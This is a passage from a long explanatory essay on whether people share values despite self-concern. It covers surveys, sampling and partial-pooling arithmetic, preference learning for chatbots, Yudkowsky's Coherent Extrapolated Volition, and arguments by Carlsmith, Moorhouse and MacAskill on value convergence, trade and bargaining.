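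Their main opponent is Kieran Setiya, who doubts in "Selfish Reasons" (2015) that there is any such reason. Setiya holds that I can think of myself as "I" because I know myself directly, without inferring or being told what I believe or where my limbs are. If being me gave me a special reason to care about myself, it would have to come from this direct knowledge. But knowing someone directly is no reason to care more about her than about anyone else. Setiya thinks self-love justifies my concern for myself. Like other love, it responds to a person's humanity, which gives everyone a reason to care about her, and it is reasonable even though it is out of proportion to what we owe strangers.

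Guillot and O'Brien reply that I act through myself, as well as knowing myself in a special way, and that whatever I do begins by changing me. Setiya had already answered that this makes me valuable to myself only as a tool. They disagree, because acting is different from using a tool. A woman with one paralysed hand could use her other hand to move it over a keyboard, but people normally just type. Choosing a tool means asking whether it is the best one for the job, and nobody has to choose himself as the means of his own actions. They conclude that an agent can't be indifferent to herself without being indifferent to what she does.

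Even if this argument is right, it establishes less than the drug trial suggests. An agent might have to care about the state she acts from without dreading a paralysis that will begin in ten years. Guillot and O'Brien also accept that being an agent may not commit anyone to particular evaluations. So their argument supports the claim that all agents have some concern for themselves, which means that w is above zero in the formula for self and others. It doesn't determine how large w is, which is mostly what the experiments measure.

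The dispute also affects what Anna and Ben share. If Setiya is right, Anna and Ben have the same reason to care about Anna, and she just responds to it more strongly than he does. If Guillot and O'Brien are right, Anna also has a reason to care about herself that applies only to her, and Ben has a reason of the same form that applies only to him.

### How moral people think their own values are

People who want success or pleasure for themselves are less likely to see these wants as a matter of right and wrong. Jung and Clifford (2024), in *Varieties of Values*, surveyed 863 Americans from a nationally representative panel. Each respondent saw six statements, such as "It is important to me to be obedient", and rated how strongly each answer was connected to their "fundamental beliefs about right and wrong", from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). The table gives average scores among people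 who agreed with the statements.

| Value | Moralisation score |
|---|---|
| Care for the vulnerable | 4.25 |
| Fairness | 4.18 |
| Universalism | 4.02 |
| Conformity | 4.02 |
| Benevolence | 3.98 |
| Tradition | 3.63 |
| Security | 3.47 |
| Self-direction | 3.46 |
| Hedonism | 3.15 |
| Power | 2.92 |

Achievement and stimulation scored between power and hedonism. Jung and Clifford's explanation is that care, fairness and conformity help people cooperate by restraining selfishness, so people expect others to hold these values too, while ambition or a love of excitement is closer to a matter of taste. In an experiment in the same survey, disagreement over values made people think worse of one another, much more so when the values were highly moralised.

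The scores suggest that most people treat their own ambitions roughly as Nagel describes, as aims that others are free not to have. But the differences are moderate, since even power scored close to the middle of the scale, and the survey covered only the United States. The experiment also concerned people who disagree about values, whereas two people may compete for the same promotion because they agree that success is important.

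### Form, outcome or a rule for dividing

The theories give different answers about what Anna and Ben share when each of them is hungry and wants the last loaf.

| Theory | What they share |
|---|---|
| Lewis on desire | The same want, to have the property of getting the loaf |
| Lewis on value | The value of being fed, if values can be properties and everyone among "us" would want to want it |
| Egan | A meaning for the word "value", and any dispositions they happen to have in common |
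| Smith | A view of what a hungry person has reason to do, if rational people would converge on one |
| Nagel | A reason to want both of them relieved of hunger, but not a reason to promote each other's ambitions |
| Setiya | A reason to care about each of them, which each may exceed in his or her own case |
| Guillot and O'Brien | A special concern that each has for himself or herself |

Only the views of Nagel and Setiya imply that Anna and Ben have reasons to want the same outcome, that both should eat, and even these reasons don't determine how to divide a loaf that is too small. They need a rule for that, and two selfish people can sometimes agree on one. If Anna cuts the loaf and Ben chooses a piece, Anna does best to cut it in half. The rule works because their wants are alike in form, so Anna can predict that Ben will take the larger piece, as she would in his place.

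Another way to find a rule is to ask what someone would choose without knowing whether she was Anna or Ben, much like one of Lewis's gods. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both built theories of justice on choices of this kind. If only the expected amount of bread matters to her, she will be indifferent, because her expected share is

½x + ½(1 − x) = ½

however the loaf is divided. If each extra slice matters less than the one before, she will choose an equal split.

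But real people know who they are, so if Anna already has the loaf, she has no selfish reason to let Ben choose a piece, and she may not think that fairness requires it either. The strict egalitarians, liberal egalitarians and libertarians in the 2007 experiment by Cappelen and colleagues disagreed about what was fair. If Anna baked the loaf from flour that Ben paid for, the three groups could divide it differently even if nobody was selfish.

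## Estimating what people share from a sample of people

Nobody can survey all of humanity, so claims about shared values rest on samples. A large sample from one country is good enough for some purposes, but not for estimating humanity's average, even though most of the variation in the surveys lies within countries.

### What a thousand people from one country are worth

Suppose researchers want to know how strongly people around the world wish for adventure, and they interview n people in one country, chosen at random. Set the total variance to 1 and let ρ be the between-group share, so that the variance is ρ between countries and 1 − ρ within them. The researchers' estimate can be wrong because their country's average differs from the world's, which adds ρ to the variance of the error. It can also be wrong because their n respondents differ from their compatriots, which adds (1 − ρ)/n.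 A random sample of m people from the whole world would have an error variance of 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

m = 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If ρ is 0.10, a thousand people from one country provide about as much information as 10 people drawn from the whole world. Interviewing more of them adds little, because a hundred already provide about as much as 9, and a million would still provide only about as much as 10. More interviews reduce the second part of the error but not the first, so the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ.

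Visiting more countries greatly reduces the error, because its first part falls to ρ/k with k countries. The table shows how informative a thousand interviews are for a ρ of 0.10 and for a ρ of 0.033, the median for the 30 aspects of personality discussed earlier.

| Where the 1,000 people live | Worth if ρ is 0.10 | Worth if ρ is 0.033 |
|---|---|---|
| One country | 10 | 29 |
| Five countries | 48 | 132 |
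| Fifty countries | 345 | 615 |

If researchers surveyed a thousand people from one country on a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points and treated them as a random sample of humanity, they would report a margin of error of about 0.6 points. The real margin would be about 6.2 points, and probably larger in practice, because researchers tend to study their own country and rarely choose one at random.

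The same thousand people do give a good estimate of how much individuals vary, provided that other countries have a similar internal spread. They are also nearly as good as a world sample for predicting a single stranger's score. A guess at a random person's score is typically off by 10 points if it uses the true world average, and by 10.5 if it uses the average of a randomly chosen foreign country. But a machine that serves millions of people with the wrong country's average errs in the same direction for whole populations, so its errors don't cancel out.

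### Partial pooling

Suppose nine people in a small country have an average score of 58, while the world average is 50. Taking the 58 at face value relies on nine people, and using 50 ignores them. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two:

estimate = λ × 58 + (1 − λ) × 50

where λ = B / (B + W/n)

B and W are again the variances between and within countries. With a B of 10, a W of 90 and nine respondents, λ is 0.5 and the estimate is 54. Using only the country's own average or only the overall average would give an average squared error of 10, and partial pooling halves it to 5. With a hundred respondents, λ would be 0.92, so the country's own answers would get almost all the weight.

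The same method works for individuals. If one of the nine scored 70 and the answers have a reliability of 0.6, the best estimate for that person is 54 + 0.6 × (70 − 54), or 63.6. A full model estimates the person, the country and the species together, along with B and W. If countries differ very little, B is small and every country's estimate moves most of the way to the common average, but if they differ a lot, the estimates barely move.

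Complete pooling within a country produces the largest errors for minorities. Suppose 90% of a population averages 48 and the other 10%, a religious minority, averages 68. The national average is 50. A model that applies this average to everyone is 2 points too high for the typical member of the majority and 18 points too low for the typical member of the minority. A larger sample with the same proportions would not change either error.

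A model with an extra level for groups inside the country can estimate the minority separately, but it still pulls small samples towards the national average. If groups differ as much as the countries above do, nine respondents from the minority would produce an estimate of 59, and a hundred would produce 66.5. This partial pooling makes errors smaller on average across many groups, but larger for groups that really are unusual. The best remedy is to interview more members of those groups than their share of the population would call for.

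### A robot that wants coffee

AI researchers face this kind of inference when they build machines that learn what people want. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches someone's behaviour and infers a formula for scoring outcomes, called a reward function, that would explain it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) against letting the machine adopt that function as its own. For example, a robot that infers from a person's behaviour that they want coffee in the morning should not come to want coffee itself.

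Their alternative is a game with two players, a human who knows the reward function and a robot that doesn't. The robot's payoff is exactly the human's reward, so if Anna wants coffee, the robot wants Anna to have coffee rather than wanting coffee for itself. As it watches her, it gets better at serving her, but its objective stays the same.

This solves the problem for one person. If a robot serves both Anna and Ben by maximising the total bread they get, it has no basis for choosing how to split the last loaf, because every split gives the same total. Watching them longer won't help, because the robot has already learned what they want.

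A machine that pools people's wants without replacing the "I" can also find agreement where there is none. In the earlier example of the shared river, people in Northland and people in Southland each wanted, on average, 68% of the water for their own country. A model trained on those answers would learn that the right share for "my country" is 68%, and would allot a total of 136% of the water to the two countries.

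Replacing "my country" with its name also changes how informative a sample is. When people are asked how much their own country should get, the two populations give identical answers (a ρ of 0), so a thousand Northlanders are as informative as a thousand people from both countries. When they are asked how much Northland should get, ρ is 0.64, and the same thousand Northlanders are less informative than two people drawn from both countries.

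### Training on ratings as a kind of vote

Developers of chatbots usually learn from ratings. People compare two answers to the same request, and the developer fits a model that gives each answer a score r, so that the chance of a rater preferring answer a to answer b is

1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

This assumes that all raters share one set of scores and differ only by chance. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what happens when raters differ in background, knowledge or the criteria they apply, and the model is not given this "hidden context". The fitted scores then rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

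The Borda count gives too little weight to strong preferences. In an example from *Distributional Preference Learning*, this hurts low-income students who care a lot about information on Pell Grants, a form of American student aid. If 20% of students gain 10 points from an answer that covers the grants, and the other 80% lose 1 point because it's longer, the longer answer is better by 1.2 points on average. But 80% of raters prefer the shorter one, so the model learns to leave the grants out.

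With three or more answers, the rule can also rank another answer above the one that wins every head-to-head vote, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both of the others by 60 to 40, so its Borda count is 60%. B gets 40% of the vote against A and 100% against C, so its count is 70% and it comes first. B might be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But if the developer had left out C, A would have won. What the model learns about people's values therefore depends partly on which answers the raters saw.

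Conflicts of interest are also a kind of hidden context. If half the raters are Northlanders and half are Southlanders, and all favour their own country, they will split evenly between a plan that gives Northland most of the water and one that gives it to Southland. The model would give the two plans equal scores, as it would if nobody cared about water. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, which would at least make such disagreement visible.

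In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object to adding up preferences at all. They argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone affected should negotiate those standards. This addresses Anna and Ben's problem better than a larger dataset would, because they lack a rule for dividing the loaf. But it requires people to agree on standards, and in the World Values Survey, countries differed most in their judgements of what it is acceptable for anyone to do.

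### Everyday requests in five countries

Whether countries differ may depend on the choices people are given. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot, such as for help with public speaking, and picked the best of four answers. For most requests, three of the answers differed along one of two dimensions that political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression.

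Both dimensions separate countries well in the World Values Survey, but here they explained hardly any of the variation between countries. The distributions of scores looked much the same in all five countries, with wide variation inside each. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the requests were ordinary and non-political. The survey covers God, abortion and national pride, whereas national traditions have little bearing on tasks such as writing headlines for holiday blogs.

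Chance probably explains some of the result, because each participant answered only about seven requests on each dimension. People who picked among the three answers at random would also have average scores near the middle, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random picking widens the spread within countries and makes the countries look alike, so the study can't show precisely how much people disagree.

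The number of countries also matters here. If ρ is 0.10, the 15,000 participants provide about as much information as 50 people drawn at random from the whole world. If ρ is only 0.01 for everyday requests, they provide about as much as 480.

Zhang and colleagues also put the requests to 21 language models. The models' answers in English almost all leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. In 60 to 80% of cases, four answers from the same model didn't include a single traditional one, or a single survival one. This matters because developers usually have people rate answers written by models. A rater who would prefer a religious answer to a request about grief can't choose one if no model has written one, and the data will look as though nobody wanted it.

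Asking the model to write four answers that represent diverse values reduced the problem. The proportion of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the proportion with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For 2,582 of the requests, at least ten people rated the same answers, so researchers can measure disagreement directly rather than treat it as noise.

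### How well group labels predict individuals

When differences between countries account for 10% of the variation in people's values, knowing someone's country improves a guess about their values only slightly, and knowing their age or education usually adds little.

Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tested such predictions in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, using answers to the World Values Survey. They converted the answers of about 93,000 people into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". For 800 of these people, various methods then had to predict which statement the person had chosen on questions where the method hadn't seen their answer. The table gives each method's accuracy when most questions had only two options, such as satisfied and dissatisfied. GPT-4o is a language model OpenAI released in 2024, and the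 trained model is a smaller one that the researchers trained on other people's survey answers.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 45% |
| GPT-4o, knowing nothing about the person | 55% |
| GPT-4o, knowing only demographic facts | 60% |
| GPT-4o, knowing 200 of the person's other answers | 63% |
| The most common answer worldwide | 65% |
| Trained model, knowing only demographic facts | 67% |
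| Majority answer among the most similar respondents | 74% |
| Trained model, knowing 200 of the person's other answers | 75% |

(One of Jiang and colleagues' tables appears to have its column headings switched. The 67% follows their text and their other results.)

Predictions based on demographic facts were only about 2 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the world's most common answer, while predictions based on a person's own answers to other questions were about 10 points more accurate. Yet GPT-4o, given 200 of a person's answers, did worse than always guessing the most common answer. It had plenty of information about the individual but a poor estimate of what people in general say, a mistake that partial pooling avoids. More recent models may do better.

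The 65% also roughly measures how much people agree, though some of that agreement is only in form, as with the question about the importance of family.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, reached a similar result with ratings of hate speech, offensive chatbot replies and moral dilemmas. They had a language model read a person's earlier ratings and write a short description of that person's values. A second model used the description to predict the person's other ratings. On the four largest datasets, the descriptions kept over 70% of the useful information in the earlier ratings, measured by how much they improved the predictions. Demographic facts generally added little, except in a survey of American political opinions, where party and ideology were highly informative.

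Sorensen and colleagues then sorted people into groups by their values instead of their demographics. On the political survey and the chatbot replies, two groups kept 51% and 60% of the useful information, and eight groups did about as well as a separate description for each person. Groups worked less well for hate speech and moral judgements, perhaps because disagreement there has more sources. The value-based groups predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. Partial pooling can use groups like these too, so it doesn't require assuming that people divide by nationality or age.

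### Personal values and local norms

People sometimes do what their neighbours expect even when they would rather do something else. A machine that learns from their behaviour could mistake a local custom for a personal wish. Two studies from 2026 tried to separate the two by asking about both.

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States short scenarios in which a custom conflicts with a preference. At a family dinner in Ukraine, for example, a guest can finish the meal and compliment the host, as custom suggests, or leave some food to show that he is satisfied. Participants said what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. Brazilians and Indians allowed themselves more freedom than they considered socially appropriate, while Americans and South Africans allowed themselves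 slightly less. These gaps were modest overall.

The country where the scenario took place predicted people's choices best, ahead of the country they came from. Age and sex had no significant effect. People apparently adjust their choices to the country they are in, so a machine with data only on their behavior at home would mispredict what they'd do abroad.

Participants agreed least about scenarios set in their own country. Borah and colleagues suggest that people see more room for exceptions in customs they know well. That is plausible, but group size alone could produce the pattern if the groups judging their own country were larger. The researchers calculated agreement separately for each scenario and demographic group, and many of these groups must have been very small. Small groups look more unanimous than they are, because among three people, at least two always choose the same option.

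Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore about their own values and those of their community. The two sets of answers were similar but not the same. On Schwartz's values, demographic groups within a country differed by an average of 0.306 points, nearly as much as the countries differed from one another (0.354). But the groups were smaller than the national samples, so chance inflates the within-country figure more.

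Yao and colleagues told language models to play members of these communities. The models mostly expressed values closer to those people attributed to their community than to those people held themselves. The models also varied less than real people did, and resembled adults under 45 more than older adults. Replacing interviews with such simulations would therefore make populations look more uniform and more conventional than they are.

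Participants' answers to Schwartz's questionnaire, which measures values in the abstract, predicted which of two values they would put first in a concrete case only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ratings of chatbot answers have a different weakness, as they may reflect helpfulness more than values. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons people had given for their choices in an existing set of conversations about values and controversial topics. Only 11% of the comments mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 56% mentioned helpfulness.

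A clear answer may not reveal the value behind it. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean cared mainly about whether information is accurate and verifiable, while the Chinese participant cared mainly about public safety and social order. A machine that recorded only their answers would treat them as alike, and could misjudge what they want when a true report threatens public order.

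## Would reflection bring people's values together?

Surveys, games and ratings record what people want now, but people change their minds. Some writers on AI have therefore proposed that a powerful machine should serve people's extrapolated preferences, meaning what they would want if they were better informed and had reflected longer. Lewis and Smith rely on similar ideal conditions in their theories of value. If reflection made people's values converge, today's differences would matter less, but if it made their values diverge, surveys would overstate how much people really agree.

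### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wants a machine to predict what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. In one of his examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A respects his decision but not his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. The machine would also disregard some present wants. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to become someone who doesn't hate, the machine shouldn't treat Steve's death as something Fred wants.

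Yudkowsky has his own terms for uncertainty and disagreement.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Nobody can predict what the person would want | Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow |
| Muddle | The person's wants contradict one another | Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the extrapolated want to the person today | Fred would agree about the diamond at once, but other conclusions might take him years to understand |
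| Coherence | Many people's extrapolated wants strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition | People everywhere would object to a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips |

Coherence differs from a majority vote because a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The machine would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should shut down safely.

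### Dennis, who wants to own the world

Yudkowsky imagines an objector called Dennis, who thinks it would be fair for him to own the whole world. Yudkowsky replies that he will delete the adviser's own name from any advice about what the machine should do. Dennis then can't recommend anything that would favour him, so the rule keeps self-centred wants out of the design of the procedure.

Deleting names doesn't remove impersonal demands, such as "everyone should follow Islam". Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask how they would advise an atheist American Jew who was building such a machine. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be pointless, so they look for advice that he would also want them to follow, and settle on extrapolating the wishes of all humanity. They can accept this because they expect people who knew more to see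 the truth of Islam. The atheist presumably expects them to reject it, so both sides can agree on the procedure because each is confident that it will favour their own view.

The people whose wishes the machine extrapolates may still be selfish. Suppose that even after reflection, each of eight billion people would like to own the world but would rather nobody owned it than somebody else. Giving it to any one person would then have one supporter and nearly eight billion opponents. Selfish people who each want the same thing for themselves can therefore agree on what to prevent. This doesn't help when Anna and Ben are the only people who want the last loaf, since any change in how they divide it has one supporter and one opponent.

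Yudkowsky also considers acting on each person's extrapolated wishes separately. He thinks this might be a good final arrangement but a bad starting point, because the programmers would have to set permanent rules for how people may affect one another. If the machine began with a collective procedure, humanity could still choose the individual arrangement later. Infants are a particular difficulty because a six-month-old's wishes, extrapolated without input from adults, might not include growing up into a human being.

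A note in the introduction to the 2004 text says that it went out of date within two days, and LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* also reports that Yudkowsky soon considered the proposal obsolete. He had confused a procedure for finding out what humanity wants with a description of a nice world to live in, and he decided that his rules about coherence belonged mainly to the description. If changing the procedure required compromise, people might never be able to correct the programmers' first attempt. But he kept the general idea. In a later passage that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes in *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Yudkowsky writes of a machine that wants "exactly what we extrapolated-want".

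### Reasons to expect agreement

Some disagreements about what to do come from disagreements about facts. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Better information could settle such disputes.

People's stated principles can also make them look further apart than they are. Suppose Anna says that all human beings matter equally, while Ben says that a country should look after its own. Both would spend far more on a sick spouse than on a stranger, and both give a little money after an earthquake abroad. They have much the same mixture of sympathies, but each bases a principle on a different part of it. This fits the 60-country survey, in which most people favoured those closer to them without giving them everything.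 Because they share these sympathies, Anna and Ben can probably understand each other's arguments. But reflection could push them apart if each tried to live more consistently by their own principle.

In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley proposes relying on what people already have in common. He defines human values as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have as a social species. Some serve a person's own interests and family, such as wanting all the money in the town's bank vaults. Others are compromises that help people live together, such as accepting that the money belongs to someone else. In a reply to a comment, he limits the definition to values that the great majority share and leaves open whatever people disagree about.

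The result is a partial ordering, which ranks only some outcomes against each other. Suppose Anna and Ben are mostly selfish, but each would rather the other ate the loaf than let it go mouldy. There are four outcomes: Anna eats it, Ben eats it, they split it, or nobody eats it. Anna and Ben agree on how to rank three of the six pairs of outcomes, because both put the mouldy loaf last. A machine that followed only their shared ranking would make sure somebody ate the loaf but would have no basis for choosing who. In the experiments on earned and unearned money, people who cared about fairness still disagreed about what was fair, so the evolved sense of fairness that Dearnaley could point to may not settle the choice.

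One commenter objected that ambition and the wish to dominate are human values too, and that evolution is more likely to have produced loyalty to a tribe than concern for all humanity. Dearnaley describes much of current evolutionary psychology as plausible but untested, and says that his definition only gives researchers a clear target. His proposal still involves some extrapolation. When an evolved desire harms people in modern conditions, as a taste for sugar and fat can, he would have the machine talk with them about what they would want if they knew more.

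### Small differences under strong optimisation

Carlsmith argues that we shouldn't expect reflection to bring people's values together. He begins with Yudkowsky's argument that a very powerful machine with almost human values could create a worthless future. If it valued everything people care about except variety, for instance, it might repeat one excellent experience forever. Two sets of values can match on all familiar outcomes and still differ on which outcome is best in a vastly larger range.

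Carlsmith points out that this argument applies to people as well as machines. Some of his friends would accept endless repetition, or bliss in a simulated world. If they still accepted it after reflection, Yudkowsky would have to regard the futures they wanted as worthless. Carlsmith also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a route through a city and then split. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that giving to the poor is good, but with unlimited power, utilitarians might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and believers might spend all their time singing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

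But imperfect agreement alone doesn't have such drastic effects. Suppose Anna's and Ben's ratings of possible futures are normally distributed and correlate at 0.9. If Anna picks her favourite out of a million futures, it will typically score about 4.9 standard deviations above average on her ratings and 4.4 on Ben's. Ben's own favourite would score 4.9 on his ratings, so he loses about a tenth of his possible gain over an average future. That fraction stays the same even if Anna chooses from many more futures. For Carlsmith's worry to apply, the correlation has to break down among extreme futures. If it falls to zero there, Anna's favourite is on average worth no more to Ben than a random future. Carlsmith acknowledges that the argument needs a much fuller account of when and why this would happen.

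Carlsmith calls the idea that reflection would remove the differences in people's values before anyone acted on them a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Yudkowsky had argued that failed predictions will expose a machine's false beliefs, but that nothing similar corrects its values. Carlsmith sees no reason why people should be different. They too begin with a tangle of impulses, and their final values may depend on how they happen to sort it out.

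Selfishness creates conflict even when the future isn't extreme and small differences don't grow. Carlsmith sums up the problem as "Bob wants blah-for-Bob, and Sally, blah-for-Sally", and adds that people who favour their families or communities can conflict in the same way.

At its extreme, the argument implies that each person can trust only himself with the future, and perhaps only his present self. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion and questions many of the assumptions behind it. He also expects plenty of people with absolute power would create a far better future than a machine that makes paperclips would. But he notes that societies have never depended on everyone sharing the same values. They have also relied on checks and balances, so that nobody has to find out what others would do with absolute power.

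### Would people's values drift apart?

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. People today have done little moral reflection, so their present agreement doesn't show that they would still agree after much more.

This depends on whether anything draws them towards a common view. Let V be the variance of people's opinions on some moral question. Suppose each round of reflection multiplies everyone's distance from the common view by k and also changes each opinion at random, which adds a variance of s. Then

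new V = k² × V + s

If V starts at 100, s is 10 and nothing draws people together (k = 1), the variance doubles after ten rounds and keeps growing. If k is 0.9, the variance settles at 10/(1 − 0.81), or about 53, so people end up closer together than they began but never fully agree.

Discovering a moral truth might bring people's opinions closer together, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this would be enough. The truth might seem so strange that people wouldn't act on it. If there is no moral truth, people may differ in how they choose to reflect as well as in where they start. They may also decide not to act on the conclusions they would reach through reflection. For example, someone might still buy his partner a birthday present even if he suspects that, after countless years of reflection, he could no longer justify putting her interests first.

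Moral views have converged in the past, notably on slavery and democracy, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think some of this convergence came from outside pressure. For example, the Mormon Church renounced polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Similar pressure might not exist in future, or might favour different values.

Convergence wouldn't necessarily end conflicts of interest, either, since people who all decided after reflection to put themselves first would still be rivals. To resolve their conflicts, reflection would have to lead each person to give less weight to their own interests.

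### Should selfish values be frozen or rewound?

Reflection might reduce that weight if people came to see their selfishness as a mistake. Wei Dai approaches this question in *Where do selfish values come from?* by considering three designs for a selfish agent.

| Design | What the agent cares about | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Its own experiences | On reflection, it would want to change its own design |
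| Fixed description | A particular individual, whom its unchanging goals describe in detail | Humans aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves |
| Narrowing concern | Everyone at first, but after each observation only those who have made the same observation | On reflection, it would want to change its own design |

An example from the comments shows why an agent that cares only about its own experiences would want to change. Suppose Anna is about to be copied, and one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, Anna hopes the chooser will pick the two units. Afterwards, the chooser feels only its own pleasure, so it takes the one unit for itself. Anna would therefore want to become a different kind of agent before she is copied.

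Another commenter argued that people don't need detailed descriptions of themselves, because a goal can point to whoever has it. Similarly, a file position stored on one computer refers to different data if it is moved to another. This resembles Lewis's account, in which Anna can want to have the property of being fed without knowing anything else about herself. But if Anna were copied, each copy's goal would point to that copy, so the two would still conflict.

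If an agent whose concern narrows as it makes observations examined its own design, it would freeze its current values, because further narrowing would work against them. Wei Dai thinks a human might instead decide that letting observations change her values was a mistake, and try to rewind her values. If she rewound them to before her first observation, she would stop being selfish and care about everyone again. He leaves open whether people should freeze their selfish values, rewind them or keep their inconsistent way of making decisions.

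Anna and Ben would remain rivals if they froze their values, but if they rewound them, they would want the same outcome, much as if neither knew which of the two they would be. Rewinding makes them impartial only because Wei Dai assumes that the agent begins by caring about everyone, and real infants may not. One commenter suggests that children learn concern for themselves and for others at different rates, depending on how readily they share other people's feelings. If so, rewinding might remove both kinds of concern. Wei Dai's design also describes egoists better than parents, because a father whose concern narrowed in this way would have stopped caring about his daughter once he had seen something that she had not.

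### Dividing what people cannot agree on

People who continue to disagree may still be able to divide resources in a way that leaves everyone nearly satisfied. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss an argument that great wealth would make this easier, because self-interested wants usually weaken faster than altruistic ones as they are met. Suppose Anna's satisfaction from spending c dollars on herself is log c, and each dollar she gives away is worth a constant amount, a, to her. She will spend her first 1/a dollars on herself and give away the rest. If 1/a is a million, she gives away nothing when she has $1 million, 90% when she has $10 million and 99.9% when she has $1 billion. Even if she cares only slightly about others, so that a is very small, she will give away nearly all her money if she is rich enough.

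Real billionaires don't seem to behave like this. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires hold about $16 trillion in total, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Some may plan to give more later, and others may value controlling their companies, but these figures aren't evidence that greater wealth by itself makes people mainly altruistic.

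Some self-centred wants may never weaken, however much a person gets. A person might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies. Other people want to have more than a rival. For two people with the same kind of want, the table compares what each gets from half of something with what each would get from all of it.

| What each person wants | Satisfaction from half of 100 units | Satisfaction from half of 1,000 units |
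|---|---|---|
| Ten units, and no more | 100% | 100% |
| More, but each extra unit matters less | 85% | 90% |
| As much as possible, with every unit equally valuable | 50% | 50% |
| More than the other person | 0% | 0% |

The second row assumes that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of one plus the number of units. When there is ten times more to divide, people who want as much as possible get ten times more, even if each still has only half of the total, but people who want to be ahead of others gain nothing.

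The surveys and games suggest that wants of this last kind are fairly weak in most people. Power, which includes status, had the lowest average rating among Schwartz's values, and only about 10% of the Swiss students would pay heavily to take money from someone who was ahead of them. But people may underreport a want that others disapprove of, and it takes only two determined rivals to create a conflict that no amount of wealth can settle. Nations can also have competitive wants. Northland and Southland couldn't both be the leading power in the region, even if a desalination plant gave them all the water they need.

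### Trades and threats

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more optimistic about trade between people who value different things. Suppose one group wants a pleasant world by ordinary standards and another wants as much happiness as possible in the universe. If the first group took the Milky Way and the second took all the other galaxies within reach, each would get nearly everything it wanted. Some groups could share the same resources. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

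Similar people may have less to gain from trade. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Annie and Bob both value worship but have different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob probably have more to offer Claudia than they have to offer each other, because one act of worship can't serve both gods. Similarly, Anna and Ben will struggle to trade if both want only the same loaf. Even two people who compete for status can make a deal if one cares less about it. If Anna would give up first place for $30 and Ben would pay $40, both gain at a price of $35. If neither would give it up at any price, they can't make a deal.

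People who can bargain can also make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She could threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her some of his resources. Even if he gives in, he would probably have preferred a world without her. The desire for status makes this worse, because someone who wants to rank above Bob can benefit from harming him even if he has no resources they want.

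Compromise also requires people to have something to bargain with. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that if only a few people hold power, many moral views may have nobody to negotiate for them. The powerful could then reach an agreement that left everyone else with nothing, even people whose wants would have taken very few resources to satisfy.
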